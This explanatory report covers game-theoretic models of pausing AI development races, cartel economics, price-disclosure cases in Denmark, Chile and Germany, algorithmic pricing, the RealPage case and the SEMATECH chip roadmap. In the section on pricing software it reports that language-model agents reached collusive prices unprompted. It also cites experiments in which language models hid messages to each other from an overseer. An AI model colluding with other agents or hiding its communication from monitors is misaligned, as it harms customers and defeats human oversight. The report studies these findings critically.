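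The model also depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if a finished technology stays dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. A high but constant hazard then gives firms no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every stage even makes them race further, because they have less of a future to protect.

### Slowing to the speed of safety

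A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits until the threshold catches up. If the leader is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Firms that have reached the threshold can pace, which means advancing with it at speed *g*.

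The hazard may grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety, so the paper sums it up in one number, the effective hazard. Let *R* be the value, per unit of current profit, of both firms racing for ever from the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value:

effective hazard = 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β).

If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it. Two cutoffs then separate three regions:

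| Effective hazard | What can be stable |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Racing only |
| **Between the cutoffs** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α** | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff compares both firms racing with both firms pacing. Racing adds 1 − *g* to each firm's speed, and joint progress is worth α − β, so both firms prefer to race if the hazard is smaller than (1 − *g*)(α − β). The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. The firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α by slowing to the speed of safety, so it is still better off slowing down for a while if the hazard is larger than that.

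With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the hazard falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing can be stable. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40, and racing is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + 0.9) = 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345. As in the stag hunt, both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a case that has the same effective hazard, in which a leader holds back until its rival catches up and then races again. If the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. The loss is only 1.5 per cent, but it makes holding back irrational unless the leader expects its rival to respond with restraint.

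Faster safety research can move firms from one region to another. At a hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.05 to 0.8 changes the only stable outcome from racing to pacing, because firms then give up little by waiting for safety. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does greater patience if the hazard grows with how far firms are ahead of safety. But when the hazard rises in proportion to that lead, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

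"Racing only" describes the firms' interests alone. In the model, the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. At a hazard of 0.4, both firms in the example would choose to race, even though a disaster would follow after 2.5 time units on average. Monitoring cannot help in that case, but making the firms bear some of society's losses could.

Cooperation does not always make firms more cautious. If a firm's profits grow quickly enough to outweigh both discounting and the hazard, the firms can sustain a deal in which they take turns developing beyond the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a deal can earn both firms more than pacing does. This is a form of collusion, because the firms share the gains while exposing everyone else to the risk.

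### The longest lag that pacing can survive

Firms usually see a rival's capabilities only after release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees it only at deployment. A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. In the region where both outcomes are possible and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of an endless race can deter secret racing only if the lag is short enough.

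Let *B*(*L*) be the value of cheating when the lag is *L*, and let *P* be the value of pacing. Pacing holds as long as *B*(*L*) is no greater than *P*, so the longest tolerable lag solves *B*(*L*) = *P*. The paper gives the condition, but the solution below for the worked example is this report's own calculation.

While its rival is still pacing, the cheat's profit grows at a rate of α − β*g*, or 1.5. Discounting and the hazard reduce its value at a rate of 3.9, which leaves a net decline of 2.4. Once the rival starts racing, the cheat's profit grows at a rate of only 1 and the net decline is 2.9, but the cheat keeps a head start that multiplies its profit by *e*^(0.5*L*). Adding the two periods gives

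*B*(*L*) = (1 − *e*^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + *e*^(0.5*L*) × *e*^(−2.9*L*)/2.9

= 0.4167 − 0.0718*e*^(−2.4*L*).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as racing. With a very long lag, it is worth nearly 0.417, more than the 0.40 from pacing. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when *e*^(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, so the longest tolerable lag, *L*, is about 0.61 time units. The model doesn't tie its time unit to months, but this lag is a little over half of the 1.1 units that a race would last on average before a disaster.

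Repeating the calculation for other hazards shows how much the answer depends on the danger:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1 or more** | Any |

When the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the tolerable lag grows sevenfold, so a small change in the hazard can matter as much as a large improvement in monitoring.

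Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by giving access to an embedded evaluator such as METR, which assesses AI models. When rivals choose only once, learning that they are level can lead both to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals choose repeatedly, and level rivals can both hold back because each can check that the other is not speeding up.

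### A response window that shrinks

The tolerable lag in that model stays the same while pacing lasts. Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that this lag shrinks during a pause if computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, two countries stop advancing their AI capabilities when one is six months behind the other, and computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months, although the visible gap would not have changed.

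Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the other catches it in time and ends its own pause. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the gain from cheating. As the window for catching cheating shortens, maintaining that chance requires more intensive inspection, and at the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement would stop being worth its cost to the countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to about 25 months, because it makes the pause more valuable.

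Rivals have less time to respond when they are evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Extreme danger can also undermine the threat that holds an agreement together. In Gan's main scenario, a race from the start of the pause would carry an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would deter the rival. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism depends less on those choices. In every variant that has a window, the window is shorter after two years than at the start.

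### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

Rivals who are far apart may need a different kind of deal, because the laggard gives up more by holding back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge if the laggard stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs.

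In each round, two states decide whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, a state reaches transformative AI, which brings it a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they race.

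Under the deal, the leader gains a guaranteed win, and the expected number of accidents per round is half what it would be if both did research. The laggard gains tested technology without having to develop it. Whether both prefer the deal to racing depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one numerical example, they do only when it is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway.

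With other values, a deal is possible across a wider range of gaps, but *The IAEA Solution* concludes that for valuable technologies the gap must be "neither too large nor too small". If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, since a laggard with no hope of winning has little reason to continue. Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in their example from 4 to 1, no gap made a deal possible, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

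Paying the laggard not to race can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. If the leader pays but keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before the payments stop, and a leader that expects this response will stop paying even sooner, so the deal may collapse from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader breaks its word.

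The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles such a bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without the bomb. Many of those states objected, including several that could have built one within a decade, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager present this as evidence that leaders share knowledge when laggards are close enough to be a threat. But other factors, such as security guarantees, also kept countries from building bombs. Some studies have also found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The shared knowledge can help a country build a bomb sooner if it decides to break the treaty.

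The deal restrains only the laggard. The leader keeps developing transformative AI and ends up with sole control of it, which may be safer than a race but isn't necessarily fairer. The model also assumes that knowledge the leader has tested is harmless when the laggard has it, which rules out the risk compensation that *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns about.

### More rivals, different beliefs and hidden projects

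All these models have two players. The ceiling under instant observation also holds for larger groups, but the results on slow news and trust may not. Trust is probably harder to establish among more players. If each of five firms independently has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is only 59 per cent.

The models also assume that both sides agree about the danger. In the worked example, suppose A puts the hazard at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.4. B then values racing together at 0.42 and pacing together at 0.40, so it races. A would prefer that both pace, but its estimate is below the upper cutoff of 1, so it races if B does. Roussel and colleagues found a similar result for a leader that wants to pause and a laggard that doesn't. A forecast that both firms trusted would help if it raised B's estimate above 0.5, but perfect monitoring would not,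 because B has nothing to hide.

The models only partly account for hidden projects. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that a firm's internal progress brings neither profit nor danger until deployment, and that it always becomes known after a fixed lag. A real laboratory could use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, or lose control of it before anyone outside knew it existed. Stafford and Trager examine a laggard that can do research in secret. In their model, the deal holds if secret research is unlikely to win the race or likely to cause damaging accidents. Otherwise the leader expects the laggard to cheat and refuses to share.

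These models also largely leave out false alarms. Fudenberg and Koh assume that news about a rival arrives late but is always true, and Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. Stafford and Trager come closest, with a version in which the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The laggard then cannot tell a leader that has had bad luck and has nothing left to share from one that is cheating, and the deal collapses. If every alarm set off an endless race, a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each month would give an agreement less than an even chance of lasting three years. A lasting agreement would need milder penalties and time to investigate an alarm before acting on it, but that time would add to the lag that makes cheating attractive.

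## Price transparency and pricing software: how information helps cartels

Firms that fix prices dealt with slow news and false alarms long before AI companies did. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Like a pause in a race, the agreement requires members to hold back when each could profit from secretly breaking it, although a cartel's restraint harms customers. Economists can sometimes see how prices changed when competitors suddenly learned more about each other, but no comparable record exists for pauses in AI development.

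### Why a cartel has to police itself

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated collusion as a problem of information. Once the members of a cartel discover a secret price cut, they match it, and the firm that cheated loses its advantage. If they discover cuts slowly or miss many of them, they have to either set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that cheating is less tempting, or limit the agreement to customers they can watch.

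Suppose each member earns 10 per period while everyone keeps to the agreed price. A member that secretly undercuts the others earns 18 until they find out. The agreement then collapses and everyone earns 5 for good. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let *d* be the weight a firm puts on the next period. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

10 ≥ 18(1 − *d*) + 5*d*,

which means that *d* must be at least 8/13, or 0.62. If discovery takes two periods, the cheat earns 18 twice, and it is *d*² that must reach 8/13, so *d* must be at least 0.78. The table extends this to longer lags and adds a less greedy cartel, whose members earn 7 by colluding, 9 by cheating and 5 after a collapse.

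| Periods before discovery | Weight needed, greedy cartel | Weight needed, modest cartel |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| **3** | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| **4** | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Extra members make cheating more tempting. If *n* firms sell identical goods and the cheapest gets every customer, each member of a cartel earns 1/*n* of the total profit, while a member that undercuts the others can earn nearly all of it for one period but earns nothing afterwards. For the cartel to hold, the weight each firm puts on next period's profit, relative to this period's, must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

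How quickly a cartel discovers cheating depends partly on who its customers are. Stigler calculated that if rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each secret discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and one that gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Cartels should therefore keep prices high more easily when selling to many small buyers than to a few large ones. They should do best when selling to governments that open sealed bids in public, because every member can see what the others bid.

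When customers don't reveal that a rival is cheating, a firm has to infer it from lost business. In one of Stigler's examples, five sellers share the market and 95 per cent of customers normally return to the same seller. With 20 customers in the market, a cheat can raise its sales by about 11 per cent at the expense of each rival before that rival becomes suspicious. With 200 customers, it can gain only about 3 per cent, because random changes tend to cancel out. An innocent competitor would also cross Stigler's threshold for suspicion about one time in ten.

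### Price wars without a cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price. A low price could mean that another firm cheated by overproducing or that demand was weak, and the firms cannot tell which. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger price, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then resume colluding.

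In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know it. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and the firms must fight them, because a firm that expected forgiveness would start to overproduce. Green and Porter concluded that regulators should not take repeated price wars as proof that a cartel has failed, since the wars may keep it going.

False alarms reduce a cartel's profits. Suppose profits are as in the first example, *d* is 0.9, and the alarm goes off in 80 per cent of periods in which a firm cheats and 10 per cent of honest periods. A price war then has to last four periods to deter cheating. On average the firms collude for ten periods and fight for four, so their average profit falls from 10 to about 8.6. If better information raises the detection rate to 90 per cent and cuts false alarms to 2 per cent, wars of three periods are enough, and the average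 profit is 9.7. If the detection rate stays at 80 per cent but the alarm goes off in a quarter of honest periods, even the threat of an endless price war cannot deter cheating.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of empirical studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that many cartels survive.

### Danish concrete

Denmark accidentally tested Stigler's theory in the 1990s. Makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging a quarter or more of the list price. The competition authority thought buyers would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 production sites in three regions and publish them, by name, about every three months.

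Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, tracked the prices of two grades of concrete, which rose by 19 per cent on average between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2 per cent. The clearest change came around the city of Aarhus, where four plants supplied most of the market. The authority published the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at these plants jumped by 20 to 25 per cent. The plants had once charged up to 30 per cent more or less than their average, but by the end of the period their prices were within 2 to 4 per cent of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

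The economists considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the price rise. Concrete production grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, the industry had used only about 41 per cent of its production capacity and 62 per cent of its delivery capacity, so a shortage of capacity in 1994 was unlikely. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where many plants had no close competitor to watch, which fits an explanation based on information.

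The evidence has a large gap. The economists could not show what the same plants would have charged if prices had stayed secret, because the authority refused to release its earlier data and there was no comparable region without publication. They also found no meeting or agreement between the firms. The case is still good evidence that publication weakened competition, probably through tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by watching and responding to each other's prices without making a deal.

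The firms could not easily have done this themselves. A firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association, so the association's figures would not have been credible without costly checks. The government collected real invoices and so unintentionally provided the verification a cartel would have needed. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996, noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

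### Petrol prices in Chile and Germany

Price disclosure can also work as intended. Chile and Germany both made petrol stations report their prices online, with opposite results.

Chile opened its fuel price website in March 2012 and added regions in stages until July. Stations had to update it within 15 minutes of changing a price at the pump. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2018) compared stations already on the website with stations that had yet to join. Disclosure raised margins (the pump price minus tax and the refinery price) by about 9 per cent, or 6.5 pesos a litre. Since the stations joined in only four groups, Luco had few independent comparisons, but he used statistical methods designed for that problem.

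The effect on margins varied widely between neighbourhoods. Luco used data on where people were when they looked up petrol prices on a phone app. Margins rose most where few people searched, and fell in some areas where many did. The areas with more searches also tended to be richer, so a policy meant to help drivers probably cost poorer drivers the most.

His model explains the pattern through the share of drivers who know the prices and the time a station takes to notice a rival's price cut. Faster detection makes undercutting less profitable, so stations can keep prices higher. Undercutting becomes more profitable when more drivers know the prices, because a lower price then attracts more customers. If stations start using the website before drivers do, prices rise at first and may fall later.

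Germany began disclosing fuel stations' prices in September 2013. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones and found that disclosure lowered petrol prices by about 2.7 per cent and diesel prices by about 1.8 per cent. Both reductions later settled at between 1 and 2 per cent.

The German stations learned little from the new system because the large oil companies already required stations under their brands to check local competitors' prices several times a day and report back. Drivers learned more. Petrol buyers had the most to learn because they drive less than diesel buyers and had paid less attention to prices, which fits the larger fall in petrol prices. Germany gave app developers free access to the data, and according to Montag, 44 websites and apps were passing the prices on to drivers within a year. The published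 version of the study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), adds that disclosure works better where there are many sellers and where information campaigns draw attention to it.

Neither study has direct evidence of what the stations intended. Luco's results fit tacit collusion, and he ruled out several other causes, such as joint ownership, but he observed higher margins rather than collusion itself. Sellers can also take a long time to exploit a new source of information. Luco cites research on Perth, Australia, where stations had to announce the next day's prices to the authorities. The stations took twelve years to learn how to coordinate as an effective cartel through this system, so an evaluation after a year or two would have missed the collusion.

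### When a cartel benefits from knowing less

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members knew about each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, describe a graphite cartel whose members passed around a calculator. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so every firm could see the total and work out its own market share but not the others'. Members of cartels in plasterboard, copper tubes and plastics gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were already breaking the law, so legal caution probably doesn't explain the secrecy.

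Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of information on a cartel. Information makes cheating easier to detect and helps the members set the most profitable prices for current conditions. But it also lets each member see when and where cheating would pay best.

Suppose two firms agree that each will sell only in its own country. Invading the other's market would earn a firm 20 if demand there is high and 4 if it is low, with equal odds, but retaliation would cost it 15. A firm that cannot see demand abroad expects to earn only 12 from an invasion, so it stays at home. If the firms share detailed sales figures, each will invade when it sees that demand abroad is high. Secrecy helps this cartel because the firms would notice an invasion anyway and don't need foreign data to run their home businesses. In other markets, a cartel may need the same figures to catch cheats. In several of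 the paper's examples, cartels with more patient members do best with more information, because patient firms are less tempted by what they learn.

An intermediary can be even more selective about what it reveals. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models software that has data on demand and gives competing firms only the information that will maximise their joint profit. Firms are most tempted to undercut each other in a boom, when there are the most sales to gain. If they can all see the boom, the cartel has to lower its price to reduce that temptation. The most profitable policy is to reveal the level of demand when it is low and otherwise reveal only that it is above some threshold.

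A small example shows what this does to customers. Two firms have no costs, they sell *s* − *p* units in total at price *p*, and *s* is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12. With a weight on the future of 0.55, the most profitable prices they can sustain are:

| Demand | Software reveals demand | Software reveals only whether demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Low (8)** | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| **Medium (10)** | 5.00 | 5.50 |
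| **High (12)** | 3.20 | 5.50 |

Hiding the boom raises the price customers pay during it by about 70 per cent. When demand is medium, customers pay 5.50, more than the 5.00 that a monopolist with full information would charge. The firms accept this because 5.50 is the most profitable price for a firm that knows only that demand is not low. In their main model, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the profit-maximising policy leads to prices at least as high as full disclosure does at every level of demand.

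### Programs that learn to set prices

Software may also keep prices high without any intermediary sharing information. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Calvano and co-authors as a leading example. In a simulated market, separate programs set competing prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in the long run. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

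High prices alone would not prove collusion, since a badly trained program might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and co-authors therefore examined what happened after a price cut. The programs responded with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to high prices, much like the firms in Green and Porter's model. This is strong evidence of collusive behaviour in the economic sense, but it comes from a simple simulated market in which the programs had a long time to learn.

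The best-known evidence from real markets is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The economists did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. If the software had merely helped each station understand its own customers, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern points to weaker competition. But the study did not observe the programs' strategies, so it cannot show whether they punished price cuts or simply reacted so fast that price cuts were no longer profitable.

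Language models can do something similar without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on these models set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of those instructions changed the prices substantially, and the researchers traced part of the effect to passages about avoiding price wars in the agents' written reasoning. This is some evidence of why the prices were high, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its choices. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far current ones would go.

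Agents that can communicate with each other could collude in secret. Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and an overseer could not detect them. An investigator who reads the agents' conversations might therefore miss an explicit deal.

### RealPage and American rents

The most prominent legal case about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to large landlords. The software used confidential data on rents and occupancy from many competing landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that it helped landlords avoid competition.

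Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) explain why economists take the allegation seriously. RealPage's customers manage about a third of the units in the market they describe, and in 18 per cent of local market segments, most apartment buildings use pricing software. RealPage staff told prospective customers that "a rising tide raises all ships". An empirical study by Calder-Wang and Kim found that the rents of landlords who used the software fitted a model of joint profit maximisation better than one in which each landlord maximised its own profit. Sugaya and Wolitzky take no position on whether that evidence is conclusive. They also note that RealPage withheld detailed data from its customers, as their model predicts, though the company cited legal risk as its reason.

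The government settled with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company agreed to stop using competitors' confidential current data to set rents. According to ProPublica, it also had to end the market surveys that collected such data, remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

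Around the start of October 2026, a court refused to dismiss a lawsuit against RealPage by Illinois and other states (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). A court also approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters who had sued RealPage's customers (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). In the District of Columbia's case, a judge has cancelled the jury trial set for March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). None of these decisions found, after a trial, that RealPage or the landlords colluded. The economic evidence supports the allegation, but the settlements cannot confirm it, because defendants also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

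Taking information away does not always restore competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies petrol retailers that had all received detailed data on each other's prices. One of them lost access after an antitrust settlement, and competition weakened. A firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot respond to them quickly, so its price becomes a kind of commitment that the others can rely on. The RealPage settlement is different because it restricts the shared software, but the petrol case is a reason not to assume that less transparency will lower prices.

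### How authorities break cartels

Competition authorities try to make collusion less profitable and harder to sustain. Idowu and colleagues group the authorities' methods into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance.

Leniency weakens trust between cartel members because the first firm to confess and supply evidence escapes punishment, while the others are fined. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion in 2016 by revealing a European cartel, and the Commission fined the other members €2.93 billion. Suppose two members each gain 10 if both stay silent. If only one confesses, it gets 0 and the other loses 30. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and so loses 15 on average. A firm then does better by staying silent only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will too. This makes the cartel a stag hunt, in which both firms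 do best if both stay silent, but doubt about the other can be enough to make either confess.

Authorities use statistics to screen bidding records for signs of collusion, such as contracts that rotate among the same firms or bids that are suspiciously close together, then audit the worst cases in depth. Auctions can also be designed to make cheating on a cartel easier. With sealed bids, a member can undercut the others before they can react, whereas in an open auction they can see and answer each bid at once. This is compatible with Stigler's point about public tenders, because he was concerned with what members learn when the bids are opened. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to, because the announcements could help them coordinate.

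These methods are easier to apply to AI in one way, because a designer can penalise a program directly. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, collusion between Q-learning programs fell almost to zero when a large enough penalty applied to prices above the market average. In other ways the methods are harder to apply. An owner could evade a ban by slightly changing a program and releasing it under a new name. It may also be impossible to tell whether a program learned to collude or merely stumbled on a profitable price. And a penalty on every form of coordination would also discourage useful cooperation.

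### From prices to technology races

The same reasoning about delay applies to any agreement that each side could profit from breaking. The Danish concrete case suggests that information three months old can be enough to sustain cooperation between competitors if they trust it and deal with each other for years. It also suggests that an outside body can supply evidence that the parties could not credibly give each other, as the Danish authority did unintentionally. An inspector who examined AI developers' computing records could deliberately do the same to support a pause in AI development.

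The graphite cartel's calculator supports the case for having an inspector report only whether each party is keeping to the limit, because further details could show rivals when they would gain most from secretly racing ahead. Such a report would work only if breaches were easy to detect, as they are when one cartel member sells in another's home market.

Cheating does more lasting damage in technology than in pricing. When a cartel discovers a price cut, the cheat loses its advantage almost immediately, but a developer that has raced in secret keeps what it has learned. In the first example, suppose the cheat earns 8 in each period after the collapse instead of 5, because it is still ahead. The weight needed to keep the agreement rises from 0.62 to 0.80 with a one-period lag, and from 0.78 to 0.89 with a two-period lag. If the cheat keeps earning 10 or more per period indefinitely, no amount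 of patience makes the agreement hold.

Punishment is also more dangerous in a technology race than in a cartel. A price war costs firms some profit, but it helps their customers and can end after a few months, so the cartel in Green and Porter's model can tolerate starting one by mistake now and then. Rivals that punish a suspected breach by racing might cause an accident or reach a breakthrough that nobody can reverse. They would need a response that hurts the cheater without restarting the race, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

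Buyers may also act differently in an AI race. In Germany, pressure on prices from better-informed drivers outweighed any help the system gave sellers. Customers who could compare AI systems more easily might reward whichever developer was ahead, which would push all of them to go faster. And while customers gain when a price cartel collapses, everyone may lose when an agreement to avoid a dangerous technology collapses. Leniency and limits on sharing information could therefore destroy a useful safety agreement as effectively as a harmful cartel. This problem became an antitrust dispute in 2026, when AI companies discussed slowing down.

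A safety agreement might need the opposite of a leniency programme, one that rewards employees for telling the other parties about a breach. But an authority would first have to decide that the agreement deserved protection, and it could not decide this from how the firms coordinate. Developers that delay a product to test it may exchange the same information and punish the same breaches as developers that delay it to avoid competing. The two groups differ in what they do with the time and who loses from the delay, which is harder to judge for an agreement about technology than for one about price.

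## Firms that agreed on the pace of technology: chips and car exhausts

Competitors have coordinated on technology as well as price. From the late 1980s, American chipmakers shared research and then a timetable for future generations of chips, which may have helped chips advance faster. Authorities in the United States and Europe accused carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that cleans exhaust fumes.

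### A shared laboratory for chipmakers

By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had taken much of the world chip market from American ones. In 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH, based in Austin, Texas. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how it worked. Members paid 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Department of Defense covered just under half of the annual budget of about $200 million. SEMATECH could not design or sell chips, and members could still do any research they liked on their own.

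The consortium worked on the machines and methods that every chipmaker needed. One of its first goals was to narrow circuit lines in steps from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, which would fit about ten times as many circuits into the same area. It bought equipment, experimented with it and passed the results to members. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. Several executives told government auditors that this personal contact was the easiest way to spread what SEMATECH had learned. Members could therefore learn which production methods worked and roughly when they would be ready, while keeping their chip designs to themselves.

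SEMATECH was also meant to help one group of companies against another. It accepted only American-owned companies and turned down Hitachi's US subsidiary in 1988. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. It suspended this rule in late 1991 after fierce criticism, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months early.

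### A timetable for a whole industry

In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, brought together engineers from competing companies, equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories to write a national technology roadmap. SEMATECH helped coordinate the work. The roadmap looked 15 years ahead. For each generation of chips, it gave an expected year of first production, a line width and the performance needed from each step in manufacturing. It also marked the steps that nobody had a solution for yet. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in the late 1990s, and the industry kept updating the roadmap until 2016.

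A timetable helps because a new generation of chips needs many suppliers to succeed at about the same time. Suppose new lenses and etching machines could be ready in two years, but new masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, will take three. Chipmakers have to wait for the masks, so the lens maker has no reason to hurry. If everyone can see that masks are the bottleneck, more research money can go to masks, and every supplier can plan for two years with more confidence that the others will be ready. Each supplier wants to be ready on time if the others will be, much as in a stag hunt, so a believable date can be enough even without a penalty for missing it.

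The roadmap told a company when the industry expected to need each tool. It did not reveal when a particular rival would launch a chip or what the chip would cost. But a company that merely kept to the published dates could expect to be level with its competitors, so one that wanted to lead had to be early. The expected dates moved forward between editions:

| Edition | 0.25 microns | 0.18 microns | 0.13 microns |
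|---|---|---|---|
| **1994** | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 |
| **1997** | 1997 | 1999 | 2003 |

The 2001 edition brought the date for 0.13 microns forward again, to 2001.

Leading chipmakers introduced a new generation of chips about every three years until the mid-1990s, and about every two years after that. Each generation roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, so the faster pace meant a 32-fold increase over a decade instead of tenfold.

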